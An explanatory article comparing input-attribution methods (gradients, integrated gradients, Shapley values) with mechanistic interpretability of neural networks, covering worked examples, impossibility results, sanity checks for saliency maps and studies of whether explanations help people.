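# Understanding neural networks through their internal building blocks instead of input attribution

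## Two ways to explain what a network does

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that training adjusts, not from rules that a programmer writes. The people who train a network can read all of these numbers and still be unable to explain why a photograph got a particular label. Researchers use two broad, competing kinds of explanation. *Input attribution* scores each piece of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a measurement, by how much it contributed to one output. The other approach looks inside the network for *building blocks*, which are internal parts that do a job someone can state and produce results that later computation uses. This approach is often called mechanistic interpretability.

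### What a network is made of

The lesson *Analyzing our neural network*, from the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown, describes a toy network that takes a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit and produces ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The network's answer is the digit with the largest number. Two *hidden layers* of 16 neurons each sit between the 784 pixel values and the ten outputs.

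A *neuron* is a very small function. It multiplies each number from the layer before by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result is the neuron's *activation*, a word also used for the list of these numbers across a whole layer. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter on the same task in the textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, uses an S-shaped curve for f that squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. Many later networks use the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The pixels determine the first 16 activations, which determine the next 16, which determine the ten outputs. The digit network has 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,960 weights and 42 biases, for a total of 13,002 adjustable numbers.

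A *gradient* is a list of the rates at which one quantity changes as each of several others changes slightly. Training computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to all 13,002 numbers, adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Attribution methods often use the same calculus but hold the weights fixed and treat the pixels as the variables. The gradient of the "9" output then gives, for each of the 784 pixels, how much the "9" score would change if only that pixel became slightly brighter.

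*Ablation* is a blunter method in which the experimenter switches off or replaces part of the network, for instance by setting one hidden neuron's activation to zero, and runs the test images again. If the network now misreads only the digit 0, the neuron was contributing something the network needs to recognize that digit.

One guess in the textbook chapter is that hidden neurons detect parts of a digit. The image of a 0 can be divided into four curved pieces, and each of four hidden neurons might have large weights on the pixels under one piece, so that it responds when that piece is present. If all four respond, the output neuron for 0 receives good evidence that the image is a 0. Each curved piece would then be a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents internally, whether by one neuron or by a direction across many neurons (a weighted combination of their activations).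 The four detectors and the weights that join them to the 0 output would be a *circuit*, a set of features and connections that together carry out a describable computation. A *module* is a group of units or weights that does one job and depends little on the rest of the network. The digit network would have one if a block of its neurons handled round digits and exchanged almost nothing with the others. All of this is hypothetical, and the chapter's picture of the four detectors is described there as "just a heuristic".

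### A heatmap and a chain of detectors

The two kinds of explanation differ in how they account for a classifier labeling a photograph "Labrador retriever."

One way to explain why a network gave an image a particular label is a heatmap, or *saliency map*, which colours each pixel by its importance to the label. In a photo of a dog, the head might be bright and the lawn dark. The map shows where the important pixels are, but not whether the network relied on the shape of the ear, the texture of the fur or the contrast with the background, since all three occupy the same pixels.

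The other answer describes the network's intermediate results. Neurons in early layers respond to edges, and later neurons combine those into detectors for floppy ears, snouts and fur. The ear and snout detectors feed a dog detector, which raises the Labrador score. Each of these claims could be false, and an investigator can test them by showing the network a dog with pricked ears, ablating the ear detector, or checking whether the weight between the ear detector and the dog detector is positive.

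Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, had already objected that pixel values do not correspond to the concepts people think with. In their method, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets using the activations in one hidden layer. This gives a direction in the layer that represents stripes. The analyst then measures the fraction of zebra pictures for which a small step along that direction would raise the zebra score. Because the analyst supplies the concept, the method can show that stripes matter to the zebra score but not how the network computes them.

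Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) gave the clearest early statement of the contrast between pixels and internal detectors in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published in the online journal Distill in March 2018. They doubted that pixels were the right unit of attribution because, they wrote, a pixel's meaning is "extremely entangled with other pixels", changes with simple adjustments to brightness or contrast, and is far removed from high-level concepts such as the output class. They also objected that an ordinary saliency map covers one class at a time and ignores the hidden layers, where the network does most of its computation.

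They did not conclude that attribution was a mistake. They kept it and moved it inward. Their network was GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 output classes, which runs the same set of detectors at every position of the image. The activations of one layer therefore form a cube: two axes give the position and the third gives the detector, or channel. To make the cube readable they paired each neuron with a synthetic picture, computed to activate that neuron strongly. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), announcing the article in a blog post of the same title, described the gain as the difference between learning that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" and learning that the floppy ear detector fired. (GoogLeNet turned out to have several floppy ear detectors, which differ in the droopiness and length of ear they respond to.)

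With labels on the neurons, attribution could be used to answer better questions. The team used a simple linear estimate of each neuron's effect on the output. Applied to positions in a hidden layer, it estimates whether the floppy ear at a given spot mattered, instead of whether a pixel's colour did. Applied to channels, it estimates how much the floppy ear detector contributed over the whole image. The same estimate also works between two hidden layers, where it shows what activated the ear detector. The heatmap and the chain of detectors are therefore less opposed than they look, because the links in the chain are also attributions, made between parts of the network instead of from pixels to the label.

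Summing over positions hides where a detector responded, summing over channels hides which detector it was, and keeping every neuron separate leaves tens of thousands of items to read. The team therefore compressed the cube into a few groups of neurons that tend to be active together, but they had to compute new groups for every image, so the groups were hardly reusable.

They acknowledged two larger problems. Some neurons are *polysemantic*, responding to unrelated things such as cats and cars, and other researchers had found many attribution methods unreliable. They had a partial reply to the second problem. The mapping between adjacent layers is close to linear, so attribution from one layer to the next is well founded, and in their experience attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution to the input. If that holds up, attribution is more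 trustworthy at hidden layers, as well as easier to read. But they gave no figures for this consistency, and they had chosen GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful.

### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Finding a few neurons in one network that look like ear detectors does not show that networks in general are made of such parts. Two years later, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed three claims about networks in general. It called them speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which was badly wrong.

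The claim is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and can be rigorously studied and understood. The best evidence came from curve detectors in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Both the images built to activate these neurons and the photographs that activate them most contain curves. When the experimenters rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started firing. They also set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, based on their understanding of the original, and it behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that this evidence doesn't rule out a rare second trigger. It also didn't settle the wider dispute, because many researchers suspected that networks respond mainly to texture, and a texture detector that correlates with dogs is easy to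 mistake for a dog detector.

According to the claim about circuits, weights connect features into subgraphs that people can also understand. For example, InceptionV1 detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways that span several layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to either. Olah and colleagues were surprised by this structure, because training could have produced a cruder detector that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The two pathways are only part of the mechanism, since more direct routes to the head detectors also exist. Olah and colleagues stressed that such accounts are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights change. They left that test of the dog-head circuit to later work.

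The remaining claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They described their evidence for this as anecdotal. It consisted of a couple of low-level features that kept turning up in different vision networks. They also thought the research could continue without universality, but if every network had its own features and circuits, researchers would have to start over with each new model.

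The later evidence on universality is mixed, and it depends on what counts as "the same". In vision, the evidence has supported the claim. High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) documents them in four architectures, between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the network. In the networks whose weights the researchers analyzed, the detectors are built from the same two components, one high-frequency and one low-frequency.

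In 2020, Olah and colleagues said that if artificial networks predicted a feature that biologists then found in brains, this would be extremely strong evidence. They passed on a suggestion from neuroscientists that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar, though not an exact match. They recorded neurons in mice, trained a network to predict the responses, used it to synthesise images that should excite each neuron, and showed those images to the same animals. Many neurons had a two-part receptive field, with one part responding to a fine texture wherever it shifts and the other to a fixed, coarser pattern. The team describes an open-ended search, not a test of the 2020 suggestion. How far artificial and biological networks match in general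 remains controversial, according to the overview *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

Individual neurons in language models match much less well. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five separately trained copies of a small language model. They counted a neuron as universal if its correlation with its best match in another copy was at least 0.5 higher than with its best match in a randomly scrambled version of the same layer. Under 6 percent of neurons qualified. Setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing the others changed them little. The paper describes this comparison as covering all the other neurons, which would mean that about 94 percent of the model's neurons hardly matter. That result is almost too strong, and it needs replication before other work relies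 on it heavily. Matching neurons one by one also misses any feature that two networks share but that each spreads over several neurons.

Small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) once looked like a counterexample to universality, because different networks seemed to learn different circuits for the same task. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the activations in those networks have the same underlying shape. Universality may therefore hold for the geometry of a layer's activations even where it fails for single neurons.

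### Needing parts and having them

Olah and colleagues offered their claims both as empirical statements about networks and as advice on how to understand them. The case for building blocks depends on distinguishing the two. No experiment on a particular network can settle whether understanding a complicated mapping requires breaking it into parts, because that is a question about explanation. Whether trained networks have such parts is a question of fact, and the answer could differ from one network to the next.

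It is easy to mistake one for the other. The textbook chapter describes a hypothetical face detector that checks for an eye at the top left, a nose in the middle and a mouth below, and that detects the eye by checking for an eyebrow, lashes and an iris. The chapter compares deep networks to programming languages that allow function calls. A person would design a face detector this way, and it would be easy to understand, but training need not produce one that works like this.

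The digit classifier was designed in the hope that its first hidden layer would pick out small edges and the next would assemble them into loops and strokes. The trained network labels about 96 percent of new digits correctly, but 3Blue1Brown found that the weights into the first hidden layer look "almost random", with loose blobs instead of edges. The network also confidently classified an image of pure noise as a 5. This is one tiny network, and looking at pictures of its weights is a weak test, since it could contain parts such as edge detectors in a form that nobody recognises by eye. If the network really has none, attribution would still produce a heatmap for every digit, but anyone who holds that understanding requires parts would have to conclude that nobody can understand this network, however good the heatmaps are. Conversely, a network might be full of reusable detectors, and a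 user who only wants to know whether it relies on the background of a photograph might still need only the heatmap.

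## What input attribution measures and what it leaves out

Attribution methods all give each input a score, but they differ in what the score means. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values are central to the debate over how much attribution explains. All three treat the trained network as a function F of its inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ.

### The gradient

The simplest score for an input is its entry in the gradient of the output, with every other input held at its current value:

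gradientᵢ(x) = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient at x measures the output's *sensitivity* to the input. The method needs no baseline because it depends only on how the function behaves near x. For a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂) everywhere, so the scores are the weights.

The gradient can miss an input's contribution where a function levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though only x could have raised the output from 0 to 1. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input's value, but the product here is still zero.

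### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed comparing the input with a *baseline* x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. Their method, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The network receives the baseline at α = 0, the actual input at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. All the inputs move together in fixed proportions. The integral is the average of input i's gradient over the path, and the factor in front is the distance input i travels. In the levelling-off example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1/2 × 2 = 1.

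The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral to within 5 percent, and users can check the approximation by comparing the total of the scores with F(x) − F(x′).

The user has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image for vision networks and all-zero word vectors for text, and advised checking that the network's output at the baseline is close to zero. The choice matters because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline even if the network relies heavily on that pixel being dark.

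Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued for integrated gradients from axioms because they could not think of an experimental test that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or unnatural test images. One axiom, *implementation invariance*, requires two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same scores, however different they are inside. They also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supplied four sets of axioms that single it out within a class of attribution methods.

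### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply the idea to a network, start with every input absent, add the inputs one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes when input i joins. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ)]

The sum runs over the orders, Sᵢ is the set of inputs that joined before i, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the rest are absent. These scores are also complete, since they add up to the difference between the output with all inputs present and the output with none.

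A network can't run with a missing pixel, so the user has to decide what to put in its place. One option is to set absent inputs to a baseline value. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two others, which fill the gaps from data. The observational option averages the output over cases that share the known values. The interventional option draws the missing values without regard to the known ones. Suppose a house-price model is given the size of a very large house but not its number of rooms. The observational option fills in the room counts of other large houses, while the interventional option will sometimes fill in a single room, which can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. However, the observational option can give credit to an input that the network doesn't use, because that input predicts one that it does use.

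Computing exact Shapley values for images is infeasible. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 factorial possible orders of its pixels, and a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. SHAP, the widely used software for Shapley values, therefore approximates them for such inputs.

Attribution methods can give different results even when they are calculated exactly. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because whichever input is changed from its baseline value second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

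### Two meanings of importance

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input, whereas integrated gradients and Shapley values measure an input's share of a difference in output. Readers of heatmaps easily confuse the two.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that in general no saliency map can serve both purposes. A ReLU network follows one linear rule in each region of its input space. Srinivas and Fleuret asked for scores that depend only on the rule in force at x, and that also contain enough information to recover the output. Their example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At the points (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4) the second rule applies, so the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. With baseline (0, 0),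 integrated gradients gives these scores:

- (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5)
- (4, 4) at the point (2, 2)
- (10, 6) at the point (4, 4)

The arithmetic is correct. Each path starts in the region where x₂ has the larger weight, and that region takes up a smaller share of the path as the endpoint moves away. But anyone who reads the scores as sensitivities will rank the inputs wrongly at (1.5, 1.5).

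They traced the conflict to having too few scores. Even a linear function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, which D scores can't summarise. They solved this by scoring the neurons inside the network as well as the inputs.

### Three functions with the same scores

A single score per input also leaves out how the inputs combine. For example, the functions x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 combine their inputs differently, but both equal 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1).

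For the product, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α at each point of the path. The mean of α from 0 to 1 is 1/2, and x₁ changes by 1, so its score is 1/2. By symmetry, x₂ also scores 1/2. For the average, the gradient with respect to each input is 1/2 at every point, so each input again scores 1/2.

Each input has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both the product and the average. In the product, the first input to join adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each input joins first in one of the two orders, so its mean contribution is 1/2. In the average, each input adds 1/2 in either order.

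Removing x₂ changes the input to (1, 0), where the product is 0 and the average is 0.5. A third function, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, has the same attribution scores, but its output at (1, 0) is 1. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the product is a logical AND and the third function is a logical OR.

| Function | Gradient at (1, 1) | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Output at (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
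| x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |

Suppose x₁ and x₂ stand for two symptoms and the output is a diagnosis. The first function requires both symptoms, the second gives half weight to each, and the third accepts either one. A doctor who sees only the two complete sets of scores can't tell which function the network computes. The gradient distinguishes the three functions in this case, but it can't distinguish all functions. For example, x₁ + x₂ − 1 has the same value and gradient as the product at (1, 1), but at (0, 0) it equals −1 and the product equals 0.

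Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between inputs "or the logic employed by the network".

### What interaction scores recover

Attribution has a good reply to this example, which is to score pairs of inputs as well. For two inputs and a zero baseline, the simplest *interaction score* is

F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0)

An interaction score measures how far the joint effect of two inputs exceeds the sum of their separate effects. It is 1 for the product, 0 for the average and −1 for the OR function.

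Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, studied the problem on artificial datasets in which AND and OR gates determine the right answer. They included irrelevant inputs to see what scores each method would give them. In their earlier work on such data, every saliency method they tried missed some of the information needed for the classification, and many gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero. Scores for pairs of inputs, which they computed with SHAP-IQ and other methods, had practical advantages in telling the logical relations apart.

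Scoring pairs of inputs makes the explanation much longer, since the digit classifier's 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs. Pairs aren't always enough either, because a function such as parity (whether the number of ones is odd) depends on all its inputs jointly. Another option is to score larger groups of inputs, though a person or another method has to find the groups first. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that a bicycle remains recognisable if any one pixel is removed but not if all the pixels of a wheel are, so the wheel's importance can't be worked out from the importance of its pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can't model even some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups.

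Input attribution can fully explain what a function does if the function is a sum of separate functions of each input, F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ). With a single baseline input x′, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give input i the score fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). Scores at many different inputs then trace out every curve fᵢ up to a constant, and adding the output at the baseline recovers the whole function. If a function is nearly additive, attribution leaves little out.

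Interaction scores, however, don't show how a network arrives at its output. One network could compute x₁x₂ by multiplying, while another could compute ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4, which always gives the same number. Only the second forms a sum and a difference and squares them. Any score that satisfies implementation invariance must be identical for the two networks, whether it applies to single inputs, pairs or larger groups. That is sensible if the question is which inputs mattered in this case, but it also means that no number of such scores can reveal the intermediate steps.

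### The impossibility theorem

People often use attribution to predict what a network would do if an input changed. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that a large family of attribution methods can fail completely at such questions.

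The theorem has conditions on the method and on the models:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear. When the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.
- The class of possible models is rich enough that behaviour near x doesn't constrain behaviour farther away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
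- Some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

A case with one input shows why the method fails. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness requires the score to be F(1) − F(0), whatever values F takes between them. The functions x and 3x − 2x² both get a score of 1, but at x = 1 the first is rising and the second is falling. A score of zero also doesn't mean that the input has no effect, since x² − x gets a score of 0 but has a slope of 1 at the same point. Bilodeau and colleagues found that an analysis of cancer trials had mistakenly treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

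Suppose an analyst sees only the score for income and must decide whether the output rises or falls with income. The theorem shows that the probability of a correct answer for the worst-case rising model and the same probability for the worst-case falling model add up to at most 1. This is what "no better than random guessing" means here, since a coin flip also achieves a total of 1 (1/2 + 1/2), as does always answering "rising" (1 + 0). The theorem limits what the method can guarantee across all the models in the class, but it doesn't give an error rate for typical networks.

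Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attribution methods do better on typical networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they found the true answers by changing one input at a time and running the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods did much better than chance on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result is weaker evidence than it seems because the test treated each pixel as a separate feature, and Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had doubted that pixels are the right unit.

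The theorem doesn't rule out every use of these methods. They all give the right answer on linear models, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. An analyst who knows more about the model or its training may also do better. By definition, the scores still divide the difference between this output and the baseline output among the inputs.

It also leaves the most direct method, changing the input and running the network again. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that roughly 20,000 runs would catch over 90 percent of the dependences of a given size, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is practical for a single watermark but not for every pixel of a photograph.

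### One network, and the data behind it

Some criticisms of attribution apply to using it to study the world rather than the network. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP all give importance to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the quantity the network predicts. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second records only the same noise. A good network for predicting the signal subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading is unrelated to the signal, but the network uses it, so a score of zero would misdescribe the network. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude from a nonzero score that the second sensor carries information about the signal.

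Correlated inputs cause a related problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining a model from a different random starting point changed the most important feature in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. The paper doesn't attribute this to errors in SHAP, which computes each model's Shapley values correctly. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on either, so one model's ranking is a poor guide to another's.

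### Randomised networks

Another concern is that a heatmap might not depend on the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new heatmaps with the original. The other compares heatmaps from a properly trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them. If a heatmap hardly changes in these tests, it can't be explaining anything the network learned.

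Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient makes sharper pictures by discarding negative values during the backward pass through each ReLU. Its heatmaps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals.

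Later papers disputed much of this. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, attributed the bird's continued visibility to the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which copies the picture into the heatmap whatever the weights are. Without that factor, integrated gradients attributions changed when the weights were randomised. On a text classifier, they changed with or without it.

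Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of tasks. An image from the standard digit dataset contains only a digit, so a correct heatmap for the trained network and a heatmap for a random network may both highlight it. They added shapes to the images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its heatmaps for a random network looked clearly different.

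In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticized how the randomization test scores heatmaps. Heatmaps score better the more they change, and pure noise changes as much as anything can, so noisy methods such as the gradient have an advantage. They also showed that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it whatever the upper layers do, so the lake should stay dark in the heatmap. In tests that blur parts of the image and measure the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient. Those tests also have a weakness, because the network never saw partly blurred images in training.

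The 2018 ranking of methods hasn't held up well, but neither Yona and Greenfeld nor Binder and colleagues dispute its premise that a heatmap has to depend on the network it explains. The original warning against judging heatmaps by how convincing they look also still holds.

### Whether attribution helps people

Attribution has helped developers find real faults in cases where it was enough to know which inputs mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a chemistry network and noticed that several atoms in a molecule had identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. A flaw in the architecture made the network treat atoms of the same type alike if they had the same kinds of bonds. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the scores showed that the name "charles" was pushing questions towards "yes or no".

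Controlled studies usually test whether an explanation helps people predict a model's output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 200 participants. In each trial, participants saw a jagged curve with a heatmap over it and predicted whether an AI would label the curve A or B. The experimenters simulated the AI, so they knew its rule exactly. A peak at a certain place meant A, and a valley there meant B. The place varied from curve to curve, and each curve had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the right spot. They had 20 practice trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it.

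Four groups saw heatmaps that overlapped the true spot to different degrees. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Overlap with the true spot | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With perfect heatmaps, some participants did very well and others stayed near chance, which the average doesn't show. At 70 percent overlap and below, nobody got more than 75 percent right. The results were too uncertain to establish a difference between 85 and 100 percent overlap. The most important result is that only 14 of 51 participants could say what the AI was looking for, even with a perfect heatmap. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong rule. The heatmap showed where the evidence was, but people still had to work out what about it mattered.

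This setting was favourable because a real attribution method has no guarantee of being 100 percent correct, but unfavourable because the participants were not specialists and the curves meant nothing to them. The study also had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show how much the heatmaps helped. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a stronger design for images, with 1,150 participants. Some trained with heatmaps, some with no explanation, and some with a generic map of eye-catching regions that contained no information about the model. According to Baer and colleagues, a 2022 image study by Colin and colleagues found no clear link between how correct a heatmap was by the usual measures and how well people could predict the model's behaviour. On some datasets, people did worse with the more correct heatmaps.

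Studies of language models often compare attributions put into words with *rationales*, in which the model writes out its own reasons. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests both by giving a predictor the original input, the model's answer and the explanation, then asking it to predict the answer to an altered input. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites two comparisons of this kind by Hong and Roth, in which rationales were substantially more useful for prediction than attributions. It also warns that a second language model, now commonly used as the predictor, can bypass the explanation. Even when a rationale helps with prediction, it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

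## The argument that understanding needs intermediate parts

Input attribution leaves out the steps by which a network computes its output. The argument for building blocks is that anyone who wants to understand a complicated network has to know those steps. It has three premises:

- A flat description of a mapping lists the output for every combination of inputs, so it doubles in length with each additional yes-or-no input.
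- If the mapping is composite, meaning that simple operations feed into one another, a description can define each operation once and then give the connections. Such a description can be very short.
- A person can use a short description to predict cases that nobody has tried, provided that each part does the same job in every case.

These premises show that parts are *enough* for understanding a composite mapping. To show that understanding *needs* parts, the argument must also assume that no other short description would do, which is sometimes false. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas from a few averages without assigning a function to any molecule. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a similar approach for networks with random weights. The method carries an approximate probability distribution of the activations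 from layer to layer and estimates the average output without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. But the method predicts an average over all inputs, not the output for a particular one, and it relies on the weights being random. Training adds structure that the method doesn't yet account for.

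The condition that each part does the same job in every case can also fail. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested it on learned features from five open-weight language models. Many of these features came from sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. On average across layers, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 stayed the same, depending on the model and the type of feature. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, roughly 5 to 14 stayed the same. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture, which would mislead anyone screening for dangerous requests. However,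 one-word replacements also changed the underlying model's own prediction of the next word 21 percent of the time, and in those cases an accurate account of the model's parts has to change too.

### The parity of 16 bits

The parity of 16 bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Its table has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rows, and flipping any bit flips the answer in every row. The output is therefore equally sensitive to all 16 inputs everywhere, which shows only that every bit matters. Shapley values are only slightly more informative. With a baseline of 16 zeros, each one in an input with three ones gets a score of 1/3, while every bit in an input with four ones gets a score of zero.

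An XOR gate computes the parity of two bits, and two ReLU neurons are enough to build one:

XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

| Inputs | a + b | ReLU(a + b) | 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1) | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Fifteen copies of this gate compute the parity of all 16 bits. Eight gates take the bits in pairs, four gates combine the eight results, two gates combine those four, and one gate gives the answer. For every input, the output of each gate is the parity of the bits below it in the tree.

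This description is short enough to remember, and it supports predictions that attribution scores don't. An engineer can look for a fault by checking the wiring and then testing each gate on its four possible inputs, which takes 60 tests instead of 65,536. Suppose one of the first eight gates computes OR instead of XOR. Its output is wrong only when both of its input bits are 1, and every later gate passes the error on. The network is therefore wrong on exactly a quarter of all inputs, or 16,384, and the engineer can identify them without running the network.

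Parity is close to the most favourable example possible, because it repeats one part without exception. Almost all functions from 16 bits to one bit have no description much shorter than their table, because there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such functions but fewer than 2⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 65,000 bits.

Parity also has more than one short description. A network can add up the 16 bits and feed the total s into a single hidden layer of 16 neurons, whose combined output zigzags between 0 and 1:

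ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(s − 1) + 2 × ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2 × ReLU(s − 15)

This network gives the same answer as the 15 gates for every string of bits, uses 16 neurons instead of 30, and has no XOR gates for pairs of bits. So although gates can compute parity, a network that computes parity doesn't have to contain them.

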